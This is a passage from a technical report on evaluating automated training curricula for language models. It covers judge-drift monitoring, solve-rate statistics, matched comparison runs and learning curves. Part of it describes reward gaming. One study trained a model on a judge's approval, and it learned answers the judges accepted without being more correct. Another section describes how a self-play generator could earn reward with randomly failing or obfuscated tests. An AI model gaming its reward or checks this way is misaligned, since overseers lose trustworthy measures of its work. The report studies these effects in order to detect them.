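Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, published in June, turns anchors into a continuous monitoring method. Li designed it for companies that use a judge to monitor an AI product, where a falling score could mean either a worse product or a changed judge. In an automated curriculum, the new tasks take the place of the product's outputs. The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, choose a set of items and have people score them. Neither the items nor the human scores change afterwards.
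2. Have the judge score every anchor. The average difference between its scores and the human scores is the baseline gap.
3. After every few new items, draw one anchor at random and have the current judge score it again.
4. Keep a running total of the evidence that the gap has moved above or below the baseline. Raise an alarm if the total reaches a threshold.
5. Keep a separate total for the new items, with its own alarm.
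6. If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is that nothing changed. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or soon enough after the other, the verdict is that the judge changed. Otherwise, the verdict is that the product, or here the tasks, changed.

Each anchor task keeps the same text and human score, so an unchanged judge will give it the same score on average. Only a change in the judge's model, prompt or settings can therefore shift the average gap between its scores and the human scores. If the generator starts writing harder tasks, the ratings of new tasks should rise, but the anchors' average ratings should not change.

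The waiting period in step 6 is necessary because a changed judge also scores the new items differently, which can set off the alarm for those items first. Li tested this by giving a judge a stricter prompt. The method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 items, and in 10 with a waiting period of 300. In a repeat of the test on text summaries, these errors fell from five to none. The longer wait did not cause more false alarms, but it delayed the verdict.

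Detecting small changes requires many anchor scores. In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which changed average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one anchor scored for every 20 new items, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one scored for every five new items, it detected the change in all 60 runs, but typically only after about 500 new items. In a curriculum with 400 tasks per round, the alarm could come a round late. Developers can avoid this delay by having the judge score all the anchors at the start of each round.

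When the method detects a change in the judge, the tasks may have changed too. If both have changed, the method is designed to attribute the change to the judge, because the ratings of new tasks are no longer trustworthy. To find out whether the tasks changed, developers have to rescore old and new tasks with the same judge.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A simpler method is to run an ordinary significance test on recent anchor scores each time a new score arrives. When Li did this at the 5% level, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. The figure for text summaries was 67%.

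The 5% risk applies to a single test planned in advance. Someone who tests after every score and stops at the first significant result has many chances to be misled by a run of unusual scores. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Li's streams had 1,200 items with an anchor scored after every five, allowing up to 240 tests. A false alarm would have been almost certain if those tests had been independent, but the actual rate was lower because consecutive tests used much of the same data.

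Li's running total avoids this problem by working like the bankroll of a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next gap will be above the baseline. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the gambler plays. Li's judge scored five properties, such as helpfulness and correctness, and each needed one total for rises and one for falls. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that any of these ten totals ever reaches $100 is therefore at most 10%. In practice, the method raised false alarms in 2 of 60 unchanged streams.

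If a curriculum has only a few rounds, a simpler solution is to plan one test per round and make each test stricter. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Running each of the five at the 1% level keeps that chance at or below 5%.

### Corrections that may not transfer

When anchors reveal a shift, subtracting it from the new ratings can work if the anchors closely resemble the other items. In the essay audit, adjusting each version with 100 human-scored essays from the same collection removed the false 133-point fall on average, leaving an error with a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

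But a judge's severity relative to human scores can differ between collections. It changed by between −0.84 and +0.42 SD from the Portuguese essays to the English ones, depending on the judge. The collections differed in language, scoring rules and students, so the cause is unclear. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones also changed severity, by −0.79 to +0.41 SD on the same essays. These analyses were exploratory, but they are a good reason to check a correction from human-written seed tasks before applying it to generated ones. A correction for ratings of "difficulty" may also not work for ratings of "complexity".

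A correction can make the error worse. Zhang and Yang fitted a conversion formula to 24 anchors and applied it to other proposals. For Gemma, this increased the average gap between versions from 0.06 to 0.74 SD. The old version had given all the anchors scores between 6 and 8, so they showed little about how to convert scores outside that range.

Anchors can also give a wrong estimate of a shift's size. GPT-5.5 gave scores 0.45 SD lower than GPT-5.4 did on the anchors, but 0.73 SD lower on the larger set of proposals. Anchors are therefore more reliable for detecting a change than for correcting for it.

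For a curriculum, the anchors should include both seed and generated tasks and cover the full range of difficulty. If all the anchors are short seed tasks, developers could miss an update that changes only how the judge rates long generated tasks. When the generator starts producing a new kind of task, developers should add examples of it to the anchors and have both the old and new judges score them while the old one is still available.

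## Testing whether the new tasks train better models

New tasks can be sound and measurably harder but no better for training than the tasks they replaced. To find out whether they are better, developers have to train separate models on the old and new sets and compare the models on a held-out test whose tasks come from neither the generator nor the training data.

### Why a harder task may teach less

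In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, training compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, so the model learns from a task only if some attempts succeed and others fail.

Suppose the solver succeeds with probability p. With rewards of 1 and 0 and many attempts, the average reward is close to p. Each correct attempt is 1 − p above the average, and correct attempts make up a share p of the group, so together they have a weight of p(1 − p). Each wrong attempt is p below the average, and wrong attempts make up a share 1 − p, so together they have the same weight in the opposite direction. The average update is therefore

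update = p(1 − p) × (C − W)

where C is the average change that would make the correct attempts more likely, and W is the average change that would make the wrong ones more likely. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. GRPO, a widely used version of this training rule, also divides the rewards by their standard deviation. As *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) explains, this leaves a factor of √(p(1 − p)), which falls more slowly but still vanishes at both ends.

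With only n attempts, a group can also be all correct or all wrong by chance. The probability that it contains both correct and wrong attempts is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Solve rate | p(1 − p) | Mixed groups, 4 attempts | Mixed groups, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 88% | 99% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.16 | 59% | 83% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 34% | 57% |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.02 | 8% | 15% |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

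*DRIFT* (2026), a training method that treats tasks differently according to their difficulty, uses this formula to define medium difficulty as a solve rate between 0.2 and 0.8.

Whether harder tasks help depends on the solver's initial solve rate. A task becomes more useful when its solve rate falls from 90% to 50%, but less useful when it falls from 50% to 10%. If the solve rate p falls from 80% to 20%, p(1 − p) stays the same, even though a solver panel would measure a large rise in difficulty.

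The average solve rate of a set also isn't enough to show whether its tasks are useful for training. If p is the solve rate of a task, and m and V are the mean and variance of p across the set, the average of p(1 − p) is m(1 − m) − V. Two sets can both have an average solve rate of 0.5, but the average of p(1 − p) is 0.25 if the solver gets every task right half the time, and 0 if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case it learns nothing from them.

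Even groups with both correct and incorrect attempts can reinforce bad reasoning. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that GRPO gives a correct attempt more weight when fewer attempts in its group succeed, even if the solver guessed the answer. When one of eight attempts succeeds, its weight is √7, or about 2.6, compared with 1 when four succeed. A solver that guesses among eight equally likely answers will succeed about once in eight attempts, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess.

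### SynCo: harder tasks, but no more mixed results

*SynCo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B together, one as generator and one as solver. The generator received a report on the solver's recent results, wrote a math problem and labeled its expected difficulty. The solver attempted each problem four times, and the generator received the highest reward when two attempts succeeded. The table covers nearly all of the 2,940 problems that passed the automatic checks.

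| Generator's label | Problems | Average solve rate | All correct | Mixed | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 630 | 0.625 | 53.0% | 16.8% | 30.2% |
| Mid-band | 1,926 | 0.607 | 51.1% | 16.0% | 32.8% |
| Hard or too hard | 363 | 0.484 | 39.9% | 16.0% | 44.1% |

The labels carry some information about difficulty. The solve rate is 14 points lower for problems labeled hard than for those labeled learnable, a difference of more than four standard errors. But the share of problems with mixed results is almost the same in both groups, with a 95% margin of about 5 points on the difference. The groups differ mainly in that fewer of the hard problems are always solved and more are never solved, and the solver learns nothing from either kind.

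If all the problems with a given label had the same solve rate, more than 80% of them would have given mixed results. Only about 16% did, so nearly all the problems were either very easy or very hard for this solver. Some of the problems it never solved may be broken, because a wrong reference answer would also make every attempt fail, and no person audited the problems.

The generator earned more reward for problems that the solver got right only some of the time, but the share of such problems fell during training, from 31.3% in the first tenth of the problems to 9.5% in the last. Over the same period, the share that the solver always got right rose from 34.4% to 59.9%. The problems also became more novel by the system's own measure, so novelty didn't indicate how much the solver could learn from them.

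### PROPEL: aiming at the edge of the solver's ability

Wolf and colleagues developed a method called PROPEL that trains a task generator to hit a target solve rate, usually one to three successes in eight attempts. Running the solver on every candidate task is slow, so they ran it on one large batch of tasks and trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a language model's internal activations whether a task would fall in the target range. They used the probe's prediction as the generator's reward.

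On coding tasks for a solver with 3 billion parameters, the share in the target range rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. Using the solver itself for the reward raised the share to only 14.0% and took more than twice as many solver attempts.

The results for software repair show why this share needs to appear beside the solve rate. The generator inserted bugs into real programs, and the solver had up to three valid attempts to fix each bug. The table covers 11 repositories that the generator had not seen in training.

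| Generator | Always fixed | Sometimes fixed | Never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.1% | 9.8% | 18.0% |
| After training | 19.6% | 19.6% | 60.8% |

A developer who reported only the solve rate would correctly describe these bugs as much harder for this solver. The share the solver could learn from doubled, but the share it never fixed more than tripled. The doubling is uncertain because it compares 6 of 61 bugs with 29 of 148 and comes from a single training run.

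Tasks with solve rates in the target range can still be repetitive. After training, 74% of the coding tasks for the smaller solver were about sorting, whereas the most common topic before training made up 32%. One task was to sort a list, compute its running totals and return the last one, which is just the sum of the list. The solver got this right in two of eight attempts. A thousand variations on this task would also have suitable solve rates, but they would teach the solver very little.

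Wolf and colleagues give evidence that PROPEL produces more tasks near a chosen solve rate. They report no results from training a solver on those tasks, so whether the tasks train better models remains untested.

### When harder tasks did help

The p(1 − p) argument doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, where the model can learn from the supplied answer to a task it always fails.

In *QueST*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 50,000 programming problems and estimated the difficulty of each from how often GPT-4o's solutions produced different outputs. For each of five selection methods, they chose 3,000 problems and trained a model on a stronger model's solutions to them. They then measured the trained model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a test of competition programming.

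| Problems chosen | Score | Average solution length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 36.3 | 11,900 |
| Least disagreement | 32.4 | 6,800 |
| Medium disagreement | 36.4 | 14,100 |
| Most disagreement | 39.3 | 14,200 |
| Longest solutions | 38.4 | 22,600 |

The hardest problems by this measure trained the best model. Their solutions were about 19% longer than those for the random set, which gave the model more text to learn from, but length doesn't explain the result well. The model trained on the medium set scored 2.9 points lower, even though that set's solutions had almost the same average length. The model trained on the set with the longest solutions also scored lower.

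All five sets came from one generator and had the same number of problems, so this is a fairly clean test of selecting for difficulty. Each score averages 16 evaluation runs, but that doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

### Matched training runs

A matched comparison trains several copies of a model that differ only in their tasks:

1. Start every run from the same version of the model.
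2. Use the same number of tasks, attempts per task and training updates. If the method discards groups without mixed results and draws replacements, count the discarded attempts too.
3. Record the number of tokens each run uses, and match that as well where possible.
4. Try the same number of learning rates and other settings for each set of tasks. Select among them on separate validation tasks, never on the held-out test.
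5. Fix the stopping point in advance, and test all the models in the same way.

Two training sets often can't match in both number of tasks and number of tokens. Suppose solutions to the new tasks average 3,000 tokens and solutions to the seeds average 2,000. With 2,000 tasks per run, the new tasks provide 50% more text. Developers can run a second comparison with 1,333 new tasks, which equalizes the tokens. If the new tasks produce the better model in both comparisons, a larger budget doesn't explain the improvement. *Code2Math* matched neither tasks nor tokens, because its developers added the evolved problems to the original training set.

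The choice of comparison runs, or arms, determines what a gain means.

| Comparison arm | Explanation that a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|
| Seed tasks | Any further training would have helped as much |
| Tasks from the untrained generator | Any newly generated tasks would have helped as much |
| Seed tasks rewritten to the length of the new ones, with no added difficulty | The gain came from longer or fresher wording |
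| The same new tasks in random order | The gain came from the order of the tasks |

The untrained-generator arm matters most for a system that trains its generator, and *R-Zero* includes such an arm. Beating the length-matched rewrites is weak evidence by itself, because rewriting can do harm, as rephrasing did in *Save Your Saturated Data*. New tasks should therefore beat the original seeds too.

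When the generator adapts to the solver during training, developers can create the random-order arm by saving all the tasks from the finished run, shuffling them and training a fresh copy of the starting model on them. If this copy does as well as the model from the original run, the benefit came from the collection of tasks rather than their order.

### What SynCo's comparison arms show

Yang and colleagues tested a setup in which the generator still received reports on the solver and wrote new problems throughout, but did not learn. The scores are averages over eight math tests.

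| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.36 | 70.14 |
| Problems from the untrained generator | 75.85 | 73.72 |
| Problems from the trained generator | 78.72 | 75.20 |

The full system improved the larger model by 6.4 points, but 3.5 of those points came without training the generator. Only the remaining 2.9 points are evidence that the trained generator's problems were better. For the smaller model, the corresponding gain is 1.5 points.

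Four competition problems account for more than half of the 2.9-point difference. Two of the eight tests are AIME exams with 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points on its exam and 0.42 points on the overall average. The solver trained with the full system solved two more problems on each exam, which adds 1.7 points to the average. On the four larger tests for which Yang and colleagues give counts, it solved 56 more of the 3,438 problems, or 1.6 percentage points more.

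The paper attributes the advantage to a higher share of problems with mixed results. But that share was 14.5% with the trained generator and 13.7% with the untrained one, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 1.1 points. If the trained generator's problems really were better, something else about their content may explain the advantage.

Yang and colleagues also trained the same starting model on three public collections of generated problems, taking 2,940 problems from each to match the size of their SynCo set. Before training, the model had mixed results on 4.1% of the MetaMathQA problems, and after training on them it scored 73.7. The corresponding figures were 9.4% and 73.1 for OpenMathInstruct-2, 10.9% and 75.0 for ScaleQuest-Math, and 22.8% and 78.7 for SynCo. The set with the largest share of mixed results produced the best score, as the theory predicts. But MetaMathQA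 did slightly better than OpenMathInstruct-2 with less than half its share of mixed results, so the share is at most a rough guide to a collection's value.

### Separating order from content

An automated curriculum usually changes both which tasks a model trains on and when it trains on them. Several studies have tested the effect of order alone by training models on the same tasks in different sequences.

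In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly, for example by the number of inference steps. They trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on the easier levels, varying the order of the problems but not the number of updates, and tested them on harder levels. Easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage over random order in either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

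In one case, Mordig and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on problems with up to five steps. Its accuracy on ten-step problems rose from 5% to 60% with random order and to 63% with easy-to-hard order. On another type of problem, the larger Llama 3.2 3B reached 95% with random order and 89% with easy-to-hard order at one level. Training made a large difference, but the effect of order was small, and neither order was better in both cases. They caution that order might matter for larger models, other training budgets or more natural text, and that it might change how fast a model learns without changing its final performance.

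In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found larger effects, but no order was best overall. They fine-tuned three models on the same 20,000 math problems, sorted by several measures of difficulty. When the problems were sorted by number of reasoning steps, hard-to-easy order raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on grade-school problems to 70.9%, from 62.5% with random order. On competition problems, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy was 25.8% with easy-to-hard order, 21.7% with random order and 19.5% with hard-to-easy order. For Mistral 7B on the same competition problems, random order beat all eight orders based on problem difficulty.

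Some of this variation is probably chance. Each test had 512 problems, which gives a 95% margin of about 6 points for the difference between two models if their results are independent. The 8.4-point gain for Llama is outside that margin, but it is the largest gain among 120 comparisons, and chance alone would put about six of them outside the margin.

*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. It compares easy-to-hard order, random order, and a mixture that followed the easy-to-hard schedule but drew half of each stage's tasks at random.

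| Task | Easy to hard | Mixture | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Math problems | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Coding | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Ding and Ye measured whether an update on the hardest tasks also reduced the model's errors on easier ones. The effect was strong for Sudoku, so the model kept its earlier skills when training ended with only hard puzzles. It was much weaker for math and coding, where the model did better if training continued to include easier tasks. The explanation fits all three cases, but three cases are limited evidence.

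Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, tested content and order in one setting. They trained a small model from scratch on stories about people and objects. The stories varied in depth (the number of events the model had to follow) and complexity (the number of irrelevant people and events around them). Each training set had 220,000 tasks.

Models trained on two sets that extended both depth and complexity scored 57.5% and 58.5% overall. Models trained on two sets that each extended only one scored 51.0% and 50.3%. Mixing all the levels worked better than an easy-to-hard schedule with three stages, which worked better than one with six. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each new stage overwrites some of what the model learned before. They trained one model per set and warn that gaps of a few points may not appear again if the experiment is repeated.

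Random order is therefore a sensible default, and a developer who credits a gain to the progression from easy to hard needs to show it. Four runs can separate the two effects. In this invented example, they use seed or new tasks, each in random or easy-to-hard order:

| Tasks | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 60.0 | 60.5 |
| New | 63.0 | 63.4 |

The new tasks add about 3 points when averaged over the two orders, while the easy-to-hard order adds less than half a point when averaged over the two sets of tasks. A developer who compared only the top-left and bottom-right cells would report a gain of 3.4 points from "the curriculum" and could not tell whether the new tasks or their order mattered.

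### How large a difference has to be

Two training runs with identical tasks and settings usually end with different scores, because the order of the tasks and the solver's sampled attempts vary at random. If s is the standard deviation between such runs and each arm has k runs, the difference between two arms must exceed

t × s × √(2/k)

to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the fact that a few runs give only a rough estimate of s. With three runs per arm it is 2.78, so for a spread of 1.5 points the difference must reach 2.78 × 1.5 × 0.816, or about 3.4 points. Five runs per arm lower this to 2.2 points, and ten lower it to 1.4.

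This test would detect a true difference of exactly 3.4 points only about half the time. With three runs per arm, the true difference has to be about 4.6 points for an 80% chance of detection. The example claim earlier in the report requires a gain of at least 2 points on an outside test. Even distinguishing a true 2-point gain from zero would take about ten runs per arm.

SynCo's advantage over its untrained-generator arm looks less secure by this standard. Yang and colleagues report one score per arm. If the spread between runs were 1.5 points, the 95% margin for a difference between two single runs would be about 4.2 points, more than the 2.9 points they found. Averaged over the two model sizes, the advantage is 2.2 points, with a margin of 2.9 points. It is encouraging that SynCo did better at both sizes, but repeat runs would be much stronger evidence.

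If a claim is about a generator, each repeat of the experiment has to include generating the tasks again. Training three solvers on one set of new tasks can show that this set is good, but the same generator might produce a worse set next time. If the generator learns, each repeat should include its training too.

Small tests also add noise. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that changing only the random seed during testing made scores on small math tests such as AIME vary with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Averaging many attempts per problem removes most of this noise, but a 30-problem test is still a small sample of the problems a model might face.

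### Gains that come from somewhere else

A repeatable gain can still have little to do with the tasks. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model used in much of this research, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families. Shao and colleagues argue that the training brought out the model's existing habit of reasoning by writing code.

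Contamination is another possible explanation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, which suggests that it had seen many of the questions before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized, correct rewards improved its accuracy but random ones did not.

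Later theory also implies that random rewards give a model no information about which answers are correct. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a marking system by J, which is 1 minus the share of correct answers it rejects and minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7, and training still moves the model towards correct answers, but more slowly than with error-free marking. With random rewards J is 0, so on average the update favors neither correct nor wrong answers. A negative J trains the model towards wrong answers. This theory doesn't explain why the Qwen model improved, but it supports looking for a cause outside the rewards.

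For an automated curriculum, the danger is that almost any training might raise a Qwen model's score on a familiar test. The comparison arms protect against this to some extent, because they would gain too. But a score that rises easily in every arm leaves less room for a real difference to show. Developers can take several further precautions:

- Train at least one solver from a different model family.
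- Add an arm that uses the new tasks with random rewards. If it gains as much as the main run, the solver did not need the tasks' answers to improve.
- Use test problems that people wrote after the training data for both the solver and the generator ended, or that a program generates afresh.
- Search the new tasks for close copies of test problems, because a generator that has memorized a test can leak it into the training set.

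Mordig and colleagues generated their test problems with a program, partly to avoid contamination. Program-generated problems are less varied than ones written by people, so the strongest comparison would test models on both.

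## Reading learning curves over several rounds of generation

A training comparison can end with one score per model, but an automated curriculum runs in rounds, and developers often present its progress as a curve. Four kinds of curve are common:

| Curve | What it can show | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current tasks | How well the solver does on this round's tasks | New tasks, a new selection of tasks, wrong reference answers |
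| Judge score | How highly a judge rates the answers or tasks | Answers or tasks that suit the judge's weaknesses, a changed judge |
| Solve rate on stored tasks from earlier rounds | Whether the solver has improved on those tasks | Training on the same tasks again |
| Accuracy on held-out tests | Whether the solver has improved beyond the generator's tasks | Contamination, chance |

### Why reward on current tasks cannot show improvement

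*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, a generator–solver loop that uses a little human data. The generator receives up to five human-written examples before it writes a question. The generator trains for five steps, then the solver trains for ten steps on new questions, and the cycle repeats until the solver has trained for 100 steps.

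The solver's reward drops sharply at steps 11, 21, 31 and so on, when new questions arrive. The 8-billion-parameter model's average over nine held-out tests still rose from 49.9 to 56.7, so the drops alone are not evidence that training keeps damaging the solver.

Yu and colleagues attribute the drops to the generator writing harder questions. That may be right, but R-Few also selects questions that the current solver answers correctly at a moderate rate, which would lower the reward again at each refresh even if the generator did not write harder questions.

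Storing the tasks from each round lets evaluators separate the solver's progress from changes in the tasks. Li, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *R-Diverse*, another generator–solver loop. They kept 200 questions from each of five rounds, took reference answers from GPT-4o, and had the solver from every stage attempt all 1,000 questions. The table gives solve rates in percent. Bold marks the solver that each round's generator was trained to challenge.

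| Questions from | Starting solver | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | **47.5** | 55.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| Round 2 | 44.0 | **50.5** | 54.0 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Round 3 | 46.5 | 47.5 | **49.5** | 51.5 | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Round 4 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | **48.0** | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Round 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 | **47.0** | 50.5 |

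The bold figures stay between 47% and 50.5%, so a developer who tracked only the current questions would see no progress. If each solver's result after training on the round is added, the figures form the same sawtooth as in R-Few: 47.5, 55.0, 50.5, 54.0, 49.5 and so on, ending at 50.5. After round 5, the solver's rate on its latest questions was lower than it had been after round 1, but its rate on the round-1 questions had risen from 55.0% to 60.5%.

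Each row shows the solver's progress on a fixed set of questions. The solve rate on round-1 questions rose by 13 points from start to finish, at least two and a half standard errors. To see whether the questions got harder, read down a column, where the solver stays the same. The starting solver did 8.5 points worse on round-5 questions than on round-1 questions. That is only about 1.7 standard errors, but the five later solvers also did worse on the round-5 questions. Wrong answers from GPT-4o could account for some of the drop.

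R-Diverse also mixes stored questions from earlier rounds into later training. A solver can therefore improve on old questions partly by practicing them, so developers should set aside some questions from each round and never train on them.

### When the judge's score rises and accuracy does not

A judge's score can mislead more seriously, because training can raise it without improving anything else. Zhou (2026) demonstrated this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, published in July, with Qwen3-4B as the main model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as the task. Zhou disabled the model's extended reasoning and made it reply in a short fixed format, which held its accuracy at about 21%.

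The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing a reference answer. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou also compared the final answers with the true ones, but didn't use the results for judging or training.

After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The judge accepted roughly 1,240 answers, of which only about 270 were correct. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval.

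Other judges did not catch the errors. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

After training, each of these judges accepted correct answers only 5 to 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Using judges from all three families as the training reward did not help either, because the model learned to produce answers that all of them accepted.

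Making the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's did help. On a sample of 128 questions, Qwen3-4B then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt merely included an instruction to recompute the answer. The remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, and Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these questions when allowed to reason.

The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy depends heavily on the setting. It can't exceed 1 minus accuracy, which it reaches when the judge accepts every answer. With reasoning switched on, the model started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. The pass rate did not inflate on TruthfulQA, a test of factual knowledge on which the model was already accurate. When Zhou repeated the main experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate inflated in three of five runs.

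But low accuracy can also occur naturally. On recent coding problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reasoned normally solved about 27%. When it chose among 16 of its own programs, it overstated the success rate by 59 points, compared with 20 points for a single program. Many automated curricula deliberately choose tasks that the solver often fails, so they may be prone to this problem.

Zhou's judges rated answers, not tasks. A generator rewarded for difficulty ratings might learn to write tasks that only look hard, but the study did not test this. A report of rising judge scores still needs to include a curve that the judge does not influence, such as accuracy against known answers or a fixed panel's solve rate.

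### Stalls and declines

Held-out accuracy often rises quickly and then levels off or falls. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that the reported gains of several self-play systems stalled or reversed over many rounds. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), one cause is that generators drift towards trivial or unsolvable tasks.

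Li and colleagues propose a different cause: questions can vary in wording while exercising the same skills. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits needs the same equations as one about cars and motorcycles, but a penalty for repeated phrases would treat the two as different.

To measure this repetition, Li and colleagues had a coding model translate each question into a short Python function that solves it. The function uses generic variable names and keeps the question's numbers separate from the method. A second model converted the code into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content, and the researchers measured shared skills by the similarity between vectors. R-Diverse penalizes its generator for questions similar to others in the same or earlier rounds.

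With R-Diverse, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven math tests rose over five rounds from 42.6 to 49.0, 50.1, 50.7, 51.6 and 52.6. With R-Zero, the system R-Diverse modifies, the average fell from 49.1 after round 3 to 42.9 after round 5. More than half of R-Diverse's gain after round 3 came from two small AIME tests whose scores fluctuated between rounds, so it is less certain that R-Diverse kept improving than that it avoided R-Zero's decline.

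GPT-4o also checked whether each new question duplicated any of the three most similar earlier questions. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. The prompt told GPT-4o to count questions as duplicates if they used the same core method, and to lean towards that verdict, so these percentages are probably inflated. Part of the rise in R-Zero is expected, because a close match becomes more likely as old questions accumulate. The fall in R-Diverse is more informative because it went against that tendency.

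These results suggest that repetition is one cause of stalling, but not necessarily the main cause of R-Zero's decline. R-Diverse finished at 49.6 without the penalty for repeating earlier rounds, and at 50.5 without the skill-based measure. Both scores are above the 42.9 that R-Zero fell to.

### How a generator can earn reward while the solver learns nothing

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one model inserts bugs into real software and then tries to fix them. The generator's reward is −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a bug that the solver always or never fixes. Otherwise it is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of successful attempts. If the true chance of success is p and the solver makes eight attempts, the expected reward for a valid bug is

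1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

This is highest when p is about 0.26, so the generator does best by keeping the solver at that rate, whether or not the solver learns anything.

Wei and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the more extreme one, the generator writes a test that passes at random 26% of the time. If the rules forbid random tests, the generator could hide the random failure in the program and make the code too confusing for the solver to find it. The solver's attempts would have mixed results, which normally suggests a useful task, but success would not depend on the quality of the solution. A fixed solver panel could expose this trick, because strong solvers would do no better than weak ones.

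In the other strategy, which needs no cheating, the generator finds one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust, such as multiplying long numbers, and makes it harder as the solver improves. It could also chain routine problems together and require the solver to get them all right. A solver that succeeds on 80% of the individual problems completes a chain of six about 26% of the time. If it improves to 90%, a chain of 13 brings the rate back to about 25%. The tasks do get harder and the generator's reward stays high, but the solver practices only a narrow set of skills and eventually stops improving.

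The argument describes what a sufficiently capable generator could do, and Wei and colleagues don't report that theirs did it. Their solver improved by 10.4 points on one held-out software test and 7.8 on another over 150 training steps. They propose three remedies:

- Base the tasks on large and varied real data, such as many code repositories or documents.
- Keep the generator close to its original instructions, and stop self-play before it settles on a narrow strategy. It can still learn to write valid tasks and roughly control their difficulty.
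- Don't rely on self-play to improve natural language without continued exposure to current human language.

A generator degenerated during a long theorem-proving experiment in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The experiment trained a model, the solver, to prove 3,323 fixed theorems. The generator wrote related practice problems, and a judge called the Guide scored them for relevance and clarity. Without the Guide, the generator began producing many more problems that the solver could learn from after about 4 million generated outputs. But over 80% of its problems came to have conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems.

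The extra problems did not help the solver prove more of the targets. The estimated final level was 65.5% without the Guide and 67.1% with it. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, and this one is only 1.6. The evidence that the generator degenerated is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this harmed the solver much. Their main curve counts every theorem solved at any point so far, so it can level off but never fall. Forgetting would show up only in a separate curve of the solver's current success rate, which rose steadily in their full system.

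### A procedure for comparing curves

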